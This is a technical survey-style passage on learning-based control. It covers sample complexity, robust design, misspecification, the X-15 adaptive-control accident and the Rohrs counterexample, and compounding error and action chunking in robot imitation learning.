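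The best controller also does worse on this plant as ξ falls, with a cost that grows like ξ⁻³. Relative to that cost, the excess scales only as ξ⁻¹/N, so halving ξ doubles the data needed to keep the relative excess the same. Whether the relative or absolute excess matters depends on the task. A car has to stay within a lane of fixed width, and a deviation that is small relative to the best controller's may still take it off the road.

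### Balancing a pole by sight

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses an extensible pointer to explain robust control theory to people without much mathematics. Balancing a stick on the hand is harder while looking at a lower point on it. Moving the hand to the right carries that point to the right at first, but it also tilts the stick to the left, which later carries the point to the left. This initial wrong-way response is stronger at lower points.

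Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether learned controllers have the same difficulty. They simulated a one-metre pole on a cart, with the pole's highest visible point at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres. The controller received either the exact horizontal position of that point or a neural network's estimate of it from depth or colour images. The networks, each trained on 40,000 labelled images, had typical errors of 0.03% of the position's range for depth images and 0.25% for colour. A run succeeded if, for ten seconds, the pole stayed within 15 degrees of upright and the cart stayed within 0.6 metres of the centre.

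Xu and colleagues trained one set of controllers by reinforcement learning, with up to 10,000 practice runs and the last 200 position readings as input. For the other set, they fitted a linear model to up to 20,000 data points and applied a robust design method, which limits the worst effect of disturbances and modelling errors. The table gives success rates over 100 test runs. Its second column shows the smallest factor by which any controller must amplify sensor noise at the worst frequency, calculated by applying the theory's formula to the simulator's values.

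| Highest visible point | Least noise amplification | Reinforcement learning: exact / depth / colour | Robust design: exact / depth / colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% / 100% / 58% | 76% / 66% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% / 99% / 1% | 57% / 41% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% / 69% / 0% | 26% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Hiding a tenth of the pole cut the success rate of reinforcement learning from colour images from 58% to 1%, but hardly affected learning from depth images. Partial views and noisy sensors did more harm together than separately, as the theory predicts. Reinforcement learning also took longer to reach its final level when the visible point was lower or the images were poorer.

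The bottom row, with only 0.7 metres visible, is harder to interpret because reinforcement learning failed even with exact positions. Noise in the readings therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues suspected that on plants that are hard to control, only nearly perfect controllers earn informative rewards, so the learning program has little to learn from. Training stopped at 10,000 runs, so the experiment cannot show whether much longer training would have succeeded.

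More data increased the largest starting tilt from which the robust controllers could recover, but only up to a few hundred data points, probably because their linear model could not describe larger tilts. These 2021 results cover one simulated machine and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current methods can do. The noise amplification in the second column applies to newer controllers too, because it depends on the pole and on what the camera can see.

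### Giving up some performance for robustness

An engineer who distrusts a model can design for worse conditions than the real ones. In Doyle's example, the usual remedy is to assume in the design that the sensor is noisier than it is. The resulting controller reacts less sharply and tolerates larger errors in θ. But it stays slightly worse than the best controller no matter how much data arrives, because it is still designed for the wrong noise level.

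Venkataraman and Seiler used reinforcement learning that needs no model of the plant. They randomly disturbed the commands during training, which widened the margins on Doyle's plant and on a simple model of a flexible body. Larger disturbances increased robustness but worsened performance. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019), Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved that a similar trade-off applies to learned vision. An estimator that is as accurate as possible for the noise in its training data tends to do badly when the camera's noise changes. Larger and more varied training data make it more robust but limit its accuracy in normal conditions.

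Robust design is most attractive when data are scarce. The lower bound holds only once N is large enough. With fewer runs, a fixed controller designed without the data to work on every nearby plant may outperform one fitted to the data. On the variant of Doyle's plant, certainty-equivalent design becomes unstable if it underestimates θ by a relative error of more than about σ/8. The number of runs needed to rule that out grows like 1/σ², so reducing σ by a factor of 100 requires 10,000 times as many runs, compared with 1,000 times as many to hold the excess cost steady once data are plentiful.

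More recently, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared certainty-equivalent design with two methods that account for uncertainty in the estimate, for plants whose state is fully measured. Robust control minimises the worst excess cost over all plants consistent with the data. *Domain randomisation*, which roboticists often use to prepare controllers in simulation for the real world, draws many plants at random and minimises the average cost.

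With enough data, domain randomisation matches certainty-equivalent design up to a constant factor, provided that the range of random plants shrinks as the estimate improves. The excess cost of robust control also falls in proportion to 1/N, but its proven bound is larger than that of certainty-equivalent design when a few directions of error account for most of the cost. With 192 unknown numbers, as in the drone model mentioned earlier, the bound can be 192 times as large. But robust control can need far fewer runs before its guarantee takes effect. The number of runs that suffices for certainty-equivalent design grows with the tenth power of a measure of how costly the plant is to control, while for robust control the fourth power can be enough.

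These powers come from upper bounds, so the methods may need much less data in practice. Simulations by Fujinami and colleagues still showed the predicted pattern: robust control did better with little data, and the other two methods did better with more. The simulations also suggested that domain randomisation starts to work with less data than certainty-equivalent design, but this has not been proved. A team could reasonably begin with a robust controller and move to a less cautious one as runs accumulate. For large or nonlinear plants, domain randomisation may be more practical from the start, because the worst-case calculation in robust control is much harder to carry out.

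### Choosing a sensor with learning in mind

The sensor affects both H and FI, so an engineer who can still change the machine can also adjust the sensor. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* illustrates this with a plant in which x₁(next) = θx₁ + x₂ and x₂(next) = x₂ + u, apart from disturbances. The true θ is 1, so x₁ behaves like a position and x₂ like a speed. The sensor measures x₁ + sx₂ plus noise, and the engineer chooses s, the weight on speed.

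When the same disturbance acts on both variables and s is large, learning becomes harder in two ways. H grows in proportion to s, and the Fisher information shrinks in proportion to 1/s². Doubling s therefore requires eight times as much data, although the best controller's cost levels off at 28. Random test commands help only if they are large. Commands with a standard deviation of 1 raise the information by only about 10%. Raising the standard deviation to 100 increases the information more than 900-fold, but it still falls as 1/s².

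With independent disturbances and s between 0 and 3, a larger s lowers the cost of the best controller and makes the design less sensitive to errors in θ, but each run reveals less about θ. The paper proposes choosing the s that minimises the best controller's cost plus Tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N. When few runs are available, the second term dominates and favours a smaller s, which makes θ easier to learn. The best s rises with the number of runs, so the best sensor to install depends on how much data a team expects to collect.

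Computing the best s exactly requires knowing θ, which the data are meant to estimate. The paper suggests using the worst value of θ in a plausible range instead, and leaves the full design problem to later work.

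## Errors that more data does not remove

Even on the long chains that Tsiamis and colleagues studied, where learning the sign of one link could take decades, a learner that keeps recording eventually gets the sign right. Other errors stay the same size however long the learner records. Suppose an estimate is off by a fixed amount ε, on top of its random error. The expected excess cost is then about

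½H(1/(N·FI) + ε²)

where H is the design's sensitivity to a wrong parameter, FI the information in one run and N the number of runs. With H = 2 and FI = 100, as in the easy plant of the previous section, a fixed error of 0.01 costs as much as the random error does after 100 runs. From then on, no amount of data can cut the excess cost by more than half.

Errors can persist as data grows because the data fit two different plants equally well, or because the true plant lies outside the family of models the learner can choose from. A model can also fit its data well but be wrong in the conditions that a new controller creates.

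### Plants that look the same under one controller

An engineer wants to find a and b in x(next) = ax + bu, but has only data from a controller that always applied u = −0.7x. If a = 1.2 and b = 1, the plant follows x(next) = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, and a = 0.64 and b = 0.2 give the same behavior, since 0.64x − 0.14x = 0.5x. Random disturbances don't help, because they affect the data the same way in both cases. Every pair with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits the record equally well, even if the record is infinitely long.

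The difference matters as soon as the controller changes. For the plant with b = 0.2, the ideal rule is u = −3.2x, which brings the state to zero in one step. On the plant with b = 1, the same rule gives x(next) = −2x, so the deviation doubles and changes sign at every step. An engineer cannot foresee this from the log, because both models predict the logged data equally well.

The same thing happens in any linear plant under a fixed rule u = Kx. The matrices (A, B) and (A − ΔK, B + Δ) produce the same closed loop for every Δ, because the two ΔK terms cancel. In the example, K is −0.7 and Δ is −0.8.

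A controller that learns while it operates can get stuck with a wrong estimate of the plant. Suppose the plant follows x(next) = ax + bu, the cost is the average of x² + 0.21u², and the learning program currently estimates that a = 0.64 and b = 0.2. The best rule for that estimate is u = −0.7x. When the program applies this rule, the plant follows x(next) = 0.5x, exactly as the estimate predicts, so the data never correct the estimate. If the true plant has a = 1.2 and b = 1, the best rule is about u = −1.03x, and the cost stays 17% above the optimum however much data the program collects. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* describes the general problem, in which a controller close to the best one can reduce the Fisher information to zero for a parameter that the design still depends on, and the excess cost then need not shrink to zero.

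To avoid this, the data must have *persistent excitation*, meaning that the commands move the plant in enough independent ways to determine all its unknown parameters. For a linear plant whose whole state is measured, we can test this by forming a matrix whose columns each hold the state and command at one time step. With n state variables and m commands, the matrix must have rank n + m. In the example, every column is a multiple of (1, −0.7), so the rank is 1 when it should be 2.

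The usual remedy is to add small random commands. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, adding commands with a standard deviation of 0.1 distinguishes the two plants with 95% reliability in about 1,700 steps. On the plant with b = 1, this raises the variance of the state by 1%. Commands ten times larger need 17 steps but double the variance. Switching temporarily to another rule, such as u = −0.9x, also works. Both remedies work only if someone can still experiment on the plant safely, so a team that has only old logs can't use them.

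### Models of the wrong form

*Misspecification* means that no model in the learner's family matches the true plant. As data accumulate, the estimate still converges, but to the model in the family that best fits the recorded data. The best-fitting model depends on which operating conditions the data cover.

Suppose a plant follows x(next) = x + 0.1x³ + u, and a learner fits the straight-line model x(next) = ax + u. Least squares converges to a = 1.06 if the recorded states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and to a = 1.54 if they are spread evenly between −3 and 3. A controller that applies u = −1.06x returns the plant to zero from any starting state within about 3.26 of zero, while one that applies u = −1.54x does so from any starting state within about 3.92. More data from the narrower range would make the estimate of 1.06 more precise, but the controller based on it would still fail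 from starting states beyond about 3.26.

On a fragile plant, a tiny misspecification can greatly degrade performance. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* returns to its variant of Doyle's plant, but now the learner has to estimate the command's effect on x₁. The true effect is zero, and the estimate converges to it with enough data. The learner's model also contains a fixed number for the command's effect on x₂, which the engineer has set to 1 + ε when the true value is 1. More data cannot correct this number, whereas the errors in the previous section shrink as runs accumulate. The resulting excess cost scales as ε²H, and on this plant both H and the excess cost grow without limit as the sensor noise σ approaches zero. At σ = 0.0001, setting the number slightly more than 0.001% too low makes the closed loop unstable.

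Unlike a lack of excitation, misspecification can often be detected from the data. In the cubic example with data between −3 and 3, the straight line predicts values that are too high for x between 0 and 2.3 and too low for x above 2.3. An engineer who plots the prediction errors can see the pattern and add a curved term.

A neural network can learn to correct an analytical model of the plant. In *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, Schoch and Ryll (2026) keep the analytical model and train a network on the difference between its predictions and the recorded motion. Their simulated tasks include a quadrotor with a biased model and a hanging load that the model omits, and they report better closed-loop performance on such tasks. The method assumes that sensors can measure the variables missing from the model, such as the position of the load. It also needs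 new data as the controller changes.

Schoch and Ryll's system also learns an estimate of future cost, and the researchers warn that the planner will immediately exploit errors in it. A program that searches for low-cost commands tends to find the places where the estimate is too low. Schoch and Ryll therefore train several estimates and give them less weight where the estimates disagree.

### Controllers that leave their data behind

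A model can fit every recorded point well and still predict poorly under a new controller, because the controller takes the plant into conditions that the data does not cover. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2024), in *Data-conforming data-driven control*, call this *premature generalisation*. Linear models are especially prone to it, because linearity implies that the plant behaves the same way everywhere. Many machines are close to linear only in their intended operating conditions.

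Ramadan and colleagues simulated a plant with two state variables:

x₁(next) = 0.98x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₂²/9 + w₁

x₂(next) = 0.95x₂ + 0.1u + w₂

The original controller reacted strongly to x₂ and typically kept it within about 0.33 of zero. At that size, the squared term adds about 0.01 to x₁, while the disturbances have a standard deviation of about 0.6. A record of 500 steps therefore contains almost no sign of the curvature. The experiment included random test commands, so lack of excitation was not the problem.

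The standard method fits a linear model to the record and designs the best controller for that model. This controller reacts much less strongly to x₂, which then varies more. Once x₁ is large, the controller drives x₂ below zero to bring x₁ down. But when x₂ is strongly negative, its square is large and pushes x₁ up further, so the plant's state diverges.

Ramadan and colleagues penalized the design for any difference between the spread of the recorded states and the spread expected under the new controller. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and counted a run as stable if both variables stayed within 50 for 2,000 steps. The last column of the table gives the x₁ at which the plant, without disturbances, is on the verge of diverging, calculated from the one example controller they list for each setting.

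| Weight of the penalty | Stable runs | Tipping point in x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard design) | 23.4% | 9 |
| 20 | 83.7% | 58 |
| 100 | 93.2% | 88 |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 120 |

Under the original controller, the failure boundary is at about 450, so the standard design brought it about fifty times closer, although nothing in the record showed that a boundary existed.

In a second plant, the effect of a command also depended on x₁, ranging from about twice its usual strength to slightly reversed. The standard design was stable in 15.1% of runs. Keeping the spread of states close to that in the recorded data raised this only to about 45%, because a state that is common in the data can still be dangerous when combined with a command that is not. A penalty on the joint spread of states and commands raised it to 99.7%.

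Ramadan and colleagues devised these small plants to show the problem, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice. The controller with the 99.7% result was also close to the original, which suggests that much of its safety came from changing very little. The method assumes that a safe controller already exists and that a linear model fits the data it produces. Engineers can then lower the penalty in steps and collect new data each time, which gives them a chance to notice a nonlinearity before it becomes dangerous.

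### The X-15 accident

Control engineers met these problems long before the recent growth of machine learning. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters while it runs, using the same measurements it needs for control, so it keeps getting new data. Much of the early work, from the 1950s onwards, was for aircraft, whose response to the controls changes greatly with speed and altitude. The lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) call this period the "brave era", in which engineers would "hack a system and fly it", and list the crash of an X-15 among its disasters.

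The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, an analysis of the aircraft's systems, the third X-15 was the only one with an adaptive flight control system. It crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only aerospace accident that killed a crew member on a vehicle with such a system.

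NASA's history of the X-15 flight describes several problems that led to the crash. During the climb to 266,000 feet, an electrical disturbance made the aircraft harder to control. Its heading drifted and it went into a spin. The pilot, Adams, recovered from the spin, but into an upside-down dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. As the air thickened, the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate in pitch, and the swings grew until the aircraft broke up. Some accounts give a simpler explanation and blame the controller. An Edwards Air Force Base photo caption, *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report as attributing the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

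The adaptive controller, a Honeywell design called the MH-96, had a large part in the break-up, although it did not start the loss of control. A controller has to react strongly to each deviation in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. The same reaction is far too strong in dense air, and the MH-96 did not weaken it enough during the dive. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced this behaviour in simulation with a detailed model of the controller. Barshi, Statler and Orr examine the pilot's side of the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One crash with several causes is weak evidence about adaptive control as a whole, particularly since the MH-96 came before the theory that might have supported it.

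### Proofs that left out the fast dynamics

Several groups developed that theory between 1978 and 1980 by proving that their adaptive controllers would be stable from any starting point. The proofs assumed a linear plant and an upper limit on its complexity. They also assumed that the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between the command and the measured output. None of the proofs allowed for persistent disturbances.

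Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that no designer really knows the relative degree, because every machine has some fast dynamics that the model omits, such as structural vibration or motor lag. In their example, the designer's model is the transfer function 2/(s + 1), which describes a plant that responds over about a second. The true plant's transfer function is this model multiplied by 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which describes a well-damped part that settles about fifteen times faster.

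The omission makes the model overestimate how much feedback the plant can tolerate. If the command is −k times the output, the model is stable for every positive k, but the true plant becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17.

Rohrs and colleagues started the adaptive controller at k = 0.65, well inside the safe range, and found two ways it could fail. One occurs at 16.1 radians per second, where the true plant's response lags half a cycle behind the command, so corrections reinforce the error they should remove. When the plant had to follow a signal containing a wave at that frequency, the closed loop became unstable. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not destabilize it.

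The system can also become unstable through slow drift, which any persistent disturbance can cause. The adjustment rule changes k at a rate proportional to the error times the measured output. A disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t adds the same wave to both, so their product includes the wave's square, which is never negative. As a result, k keeps rising until the system becomes unstable. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability when the controller only had to hold the output at zero. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long but does not prevent failure.

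The output can look settled for a long time while the controller keeps receiving data and each adjustment moves k further from a safe value. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Others had suggested filtering the output or the error, but this did not solve the problem.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Adaptive control continued to develop after the counterexample. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications in the following years and, later, wide use in industry. Two decades after the counterexample, the control theorist Brian Anderson reviewed the main failures and their explanations in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005). He describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms and treats it as one of several problems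 that have remedies.

*Bursting*, another failure on Anderson's list, results from a lack of excitation. While a plant runs quietly, its data contain little information, and the parameter estimates can drift until the closed loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillations provide enough information to correct the estimates, so the plant settles and the drift starts again. Persistent excitation prevents this, but it means the plant can never run entirely quietly.

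Several modifications to the adjustment rule limit the drift directly. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough for disturbances alone to explain it, so the designer must know a limit on the disturbances. Leakage constantly pulls the parameters towards preset values, which keeps them from growing indefinitely but can leave some error even without disturbances. Projection confines the parameters to a fixed range. On Rohrs's plant, a range that ended at k = 10 would have stopped the slow drift, but an engineer who trusted the simple model would have seen no reason to choose it.

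Keeping parameters within a range that is safe when they are fixed does not guarantee stability, because adjusting them also affects stability. In the run with the wave at 16.1 radians per second, instability began while the parameters were still well within the stable range found by linear analysis. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that a smooth version of projection can make the whole adaptive loop robust to unmodelled dynamics for any initial state of the plant. Their proof covers linear, time-invariant plants whose full state the controller can measure. Dydek and colleagues also proposed a provably correct adaptive design for the X-15, though any such proof applies to the aircraft only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

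Anderson also explains that a model fitted from data, by any method, is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change that improves performance in the model may destabilise the plant. In *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, Anderson and Gevers add that when the plant is unknown, nobody can tell in advance whether the desired performance is practical. They propose limiting each change to the controller with the Vinnicombe metric, which measures how differently two systems can behave inside a feedback loop. Like the penalty of Ramadan and colleagues, this slows improvement and requires a working controller to start from.

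## Imitation errors that grow during a run

With enough demonstrations, behaviour cloning usually comes close to the expert's commands but never matches them exactly. In closed loop, even tiny errors carry over from one step to the next. *Compounding error* is the growth of the resulting deviations from the expert's path over a run. It depends on the *horizon* H, the number of time steps in the run, and on whether the closed loop shrinks or enlarges a deviation.

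Suppose one inexact command shifts the position by 0.1 millimetres. If the closed loop multiplies deviations by 0.9 at each step, the shift shrinks toward zero. If the factor is 1.1 instead, the shift grows to about 12 millimetres after 50 steps and 1.4 metres after 100.

More demonstrations do little to limit this kind of growth. If the initial error is ten times smaller, the deviation reaches any given size only 24 steps later. If the initial error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, that delay requires a hundred times as many demonstrations.

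### Counting wrong commands

Early theory suggested a milder problem. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the harm from imitation errors grows at most polynomially with the horizon H, the number of steps in a run. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, the learned controller picks a different command from the expert with probability ε at each step. The chance that it departs from the expert during the run is at most Hε. In the worst case it then fails for the rest of the run, which is at most H steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most H²ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is one step.

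A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learned controller runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the commands they would have given there, and the learning program retrains on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. *Adaptor* (2026), a paper on robots that assist a remote operator, notes that the procedure takes a lot of the expert's time and can put the hardware in hazardous states. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that in some settings a long horizon need not make imitation worse, even without new expert labels, if training maximises the probability that the controller assigns to the expert's commands.

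*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why neither the 2010 bound nor the 2024 result carries over to most machines. Both use an error measure that treats each command as either right or wrong. This works for chess moves or words, where a learner can often match the expert exactly, but a steering angle of 3.001 degrees counts as wrong if the expert chose 3. The paper's example is learning an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope at most 1, from n exact samples. A learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but in the worst case it almost never hits the exact value. Its right-or-wrong error therefore stays at 100% however large n is, and a bound of H²ε with ε = 1 is useless. Rounding all commands to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding error could then compound.

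### How good imitation can destabilise a stable plant

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation errors can grow exponentially even under conditions that seem to rule this out. Their plants are stable without any control, so the effect of a disturbance dies out exponentially. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its commands change gradually with the state, and the closed loop with the expert is also stable.

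At the heart of the proof is a pair of plants, each with two state variables and two commands. For one choice of the proof's parameter, plant 1 is

x₁(next) = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

x₂(next) = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

and plant 2 is

x₁(next) = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

x₂(next) = 0.2x₂ + u₂

Without commands, both return to zero from any starting point. In plant 1, x₁ alone would grow by 40% per step, but it also pushes x₂ in the opposite direction, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back.

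Suppose every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0. The expert for either plant sends u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. This cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁, so x₁ stays at zero while x₂ shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. The two plants therefore produce identical logs, as in the earlier examples of plants that look the same under one controller. The experts differ only in how they would respond if x₁ were not zero. The expert for plant 1 would add −1.4x₁ to u₁, and the expert for plant 2 would add 0.9x₁.

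A learner that imitates well copies the term −0.6x₂. It must also give x₁ some weight a, but the data contain no information about a. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a on plant 1 and by a − 0.9 on plant 2. Deviations shrink on plant 1 only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and on plant 2 only if it lies between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step on both plants. A controller that always sent zero would be stable on both, but it would be a poor copy of the expert. On plant 1, copying the expert removes the influence of x₂ that would otherwise stabilize x₁.

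In the full construction, half of the runs start in another region, where the expert has to cancel a curved function that no finite number of demonstrations determines exactly. The learner's error there, ε, moves x₁ away from zero in the first step, and the closed loop then enlarges this displacement. By the theorem, a learner can keep its error on the expert's states to about ε, but for at least one plant in the family its extra cost in closed loop is at least a constant times 1.05^H·ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for a run of 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

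This bound holds for every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, even if it is also given the cost to minimise. It covers controllers that are smooth, use only the current state, and are either deterministic or add the same kind of random noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a broader class of smooth random controllers, in which large errors occur only rarely. The bounds do not apply to a learner that is given the plant's dynamics, because it could consider only controllers that stabilise the plant.

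A less simple controller can avoid this problem. Suppose the plant is x(next) = ±1.2x + u and the learner doesn't know the sign. No smooth rule works for both signs, but a controller that alternates between u = 1.2x and u = −1.2x brings x to zero within two steps. At worst, it first multiplies x by 2.4. Choosing between the two rules at random also works, though there is a small chance of a long run of wrong choices.

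Such tricks are not enough if the plant may be unstable without control. For some of these plants, the error grows like 2^H under any algorithm, even if the controller remembers the whole run. The proof requires plants with many state variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps. Like the earlier bounds on stabilisation, all these results concern the worst plant in a family.

### Lower training error, larger deviations

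Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-variable version of plant 1 embedded in the full construction. They trained controllers on 8,192 demonstrations, let them run for up to 32 steps, and recorded how far x₁ strayed from zero, where the expert keeps it.

Plain cloning with a small neural network did worst, and its deviations grew rapidly during the run. With more training, its error on held-out expert data fell but its closed-loop deviation rose, so a test on recorded data would have favoured the more dangerous version. A *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a command, did better, and better still when it planned four or eight commands at once and executed them all before measuring the state again. Random commands beat every learned controller over the longer runs. Sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors at first,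 but the plant's own stability kept those errors from building up.

The experiment used a plant built to be difficult, so it provides little evidence about typical robots. But it shows that the error growth in the theorem can occur without an enormous horizon or a tiny dataset.

### Sending commands in chunks

Robot developers were using *action chunking*, which means executing several commands per observation, before anyone had a theory of compounding error that explained it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Within a chunk, the controller doesn't react to the state, so it can't feed its own errors back into the plant. If the plant is stable without feedback, deviations fade until the next chunk begins.

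The chunk has to be long enough to outlast any temporary growth in a deviation. In plant 1 with no commands, a deviation in x₁ grows to 1.66 times its original size by the third step and is smaller than at the start only from the tenth step. Zhang and colleagues prove that the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and the controller. With long enough chunks, the error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the run. Their guarantee also assumes that the learned commands would stabilise some model of the plant, though that model need not be accurate.

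One test on the same difficult plant compared controllers that used chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 commands, each trained on 100 demonstrations. All of them fitted the recorded commands with an error of at most 0.000001. Deviations still grew exponentially with shorter chunks, which meant more frequent feedback, but stayed small with longer ones.

They also used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm must insert parts precisely. The expert was a trained controller that saw the full state and always gave the same command in the same state, which ruled out explanations based on human habits or hidden information. Executing somewhat longer chunks of commands raised the success rate sharply, while predicting many commands but executing only one raised it much less. Very long chunks lowered it again, since executing 32 commands at 20 per second leaves the arm without feedback for about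 a second and a half.

Many robot arms meet the condition on the plant because they have a fast built-in controller that moves the arm to each target position it receives. The learned controller sends these targets, so its plant is the arm and built-in controller together, which is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such built-in controller, and chunking performed very badly on it.

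### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For plants that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. During some demonstrations, they add a little random noise to each of the expert's commands before it reaches the plant, so the log includes the expert's recoveries. This idea goes back to DART, a 2017 method that adjusts the noise to resemble the learner's errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that plain noise of a fixed size is enough if the plant and the expert are smooth and the expert's closed loop recovers from disturbances. The squared error over a run is then at most proportional to the error on the demonstrations times the length of the run, instead of growing exponentially.

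The noise and the learner's mistakes both reach the plant through the learner's commands, so they push the state in the same directions. The noise shows up most strongly where deviations grow fastest. The data contain little about directions that commands barely affect, but mistakes barely grow there either. The noise therefore does not have to move the plant in every direction, which persistent excitation would require.

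The log should contain the command the expert intended, without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy commands was catastrophic, but training on the intended ones improved performance even with noise of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Some demonstrations should also stay free of noise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the plant x(next) = x + u and an expert who sends u = −x, which brings the state to zero in one step. With noise of a fixed scale, the state after each step equals the latest random disturbance, which is almost never close to zero in a plant with many state variables. The noisy data therefore don't show what the expert does at zero, where it normally spends nearly all its time. A learner could fit these data perfectly and still be wrong at zero, a mistake that a single clean demonstration would expose.

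On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy data collection worked about as well as DAgger and DART, which needed several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either, because poor early controllers could spoil DAgger's data and badly shaped noise could spoil DART's. Zhang and colleagues show these gains by plotting reward against the number of demonstrations. All their tests ran in simulation, with trained controllers as experts. They caution that adding equal noise to all commands may not suit robots that do delicate work with their hands.

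### What chunks do on real robots

Two groups replied in August 2026 that chunking also helps for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunks with *delayed* controllers, which send one command at a time but compute it from an observation several steps old. If chunks worked only because the controller makes fewer decisions, the delay should not help.

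Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound on error growth for a controller that issues commands in chunks and for one that acts on delayed observations. In a simple example, the plant does not enlarge deviations by itself, and the controller's command changes by at most as much as the state. If the controller computes a new command at every step, the deviation can double each time and grow by a factor of 1,024 over ten steps. If it computes ten commands at once, each adds at most the deviation from the start of the chunk, so the deviation grows by a factor of at most 11. A delayed controller uses older observations, which contain less of the learner's accumulated error and so lie closer to the training data.

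The table gives success rates from their simulations, with the best chunk length or delay in each case. Libero-90 is a set of 90 manipulation tasks, and the other three are single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The last column shows results for a controller that picks a new random delay at every step.

| Task | One command at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
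| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay explains the whole gain on Libero-90 but only about half on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, since predictions from observations of different ages have different errors. In support of this, combining several separately trained models raised success to 87.6% on Tool Hang and 41.5% on Transport.

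The comparison was repeated on a real Franka robot arm with three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting a piece of sushi in a cup. Each task had 50 human demonstrations, and each controller made 50 attempts per task. Single commands did poorly and chunks did much better. A fixed delay gave part of the improvement, and random delays did as well as chunks or better. At 50 to 60 commands per second, well above the usual 15 to 20, delayed controllers could no longer replace chunks.

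Part of the benefit of long chunks comes from how people demonstrate. In one Libero task, the person guiding the arm pauses at a drawer handle before pulling. A controller given only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, but a chunk of commands can contain the whole pause. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is the main reason long chunks help. They trained controllers on at least 200 demonstrations per task in four simulated tasks. When the expert was a program that used only the current state, the best chunk length was a single command. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the expert altered the effect of chunk length much more than measures against compounding error did, including a form of DAgger. Controllers with a long enough memory did best when they reacted at every step.

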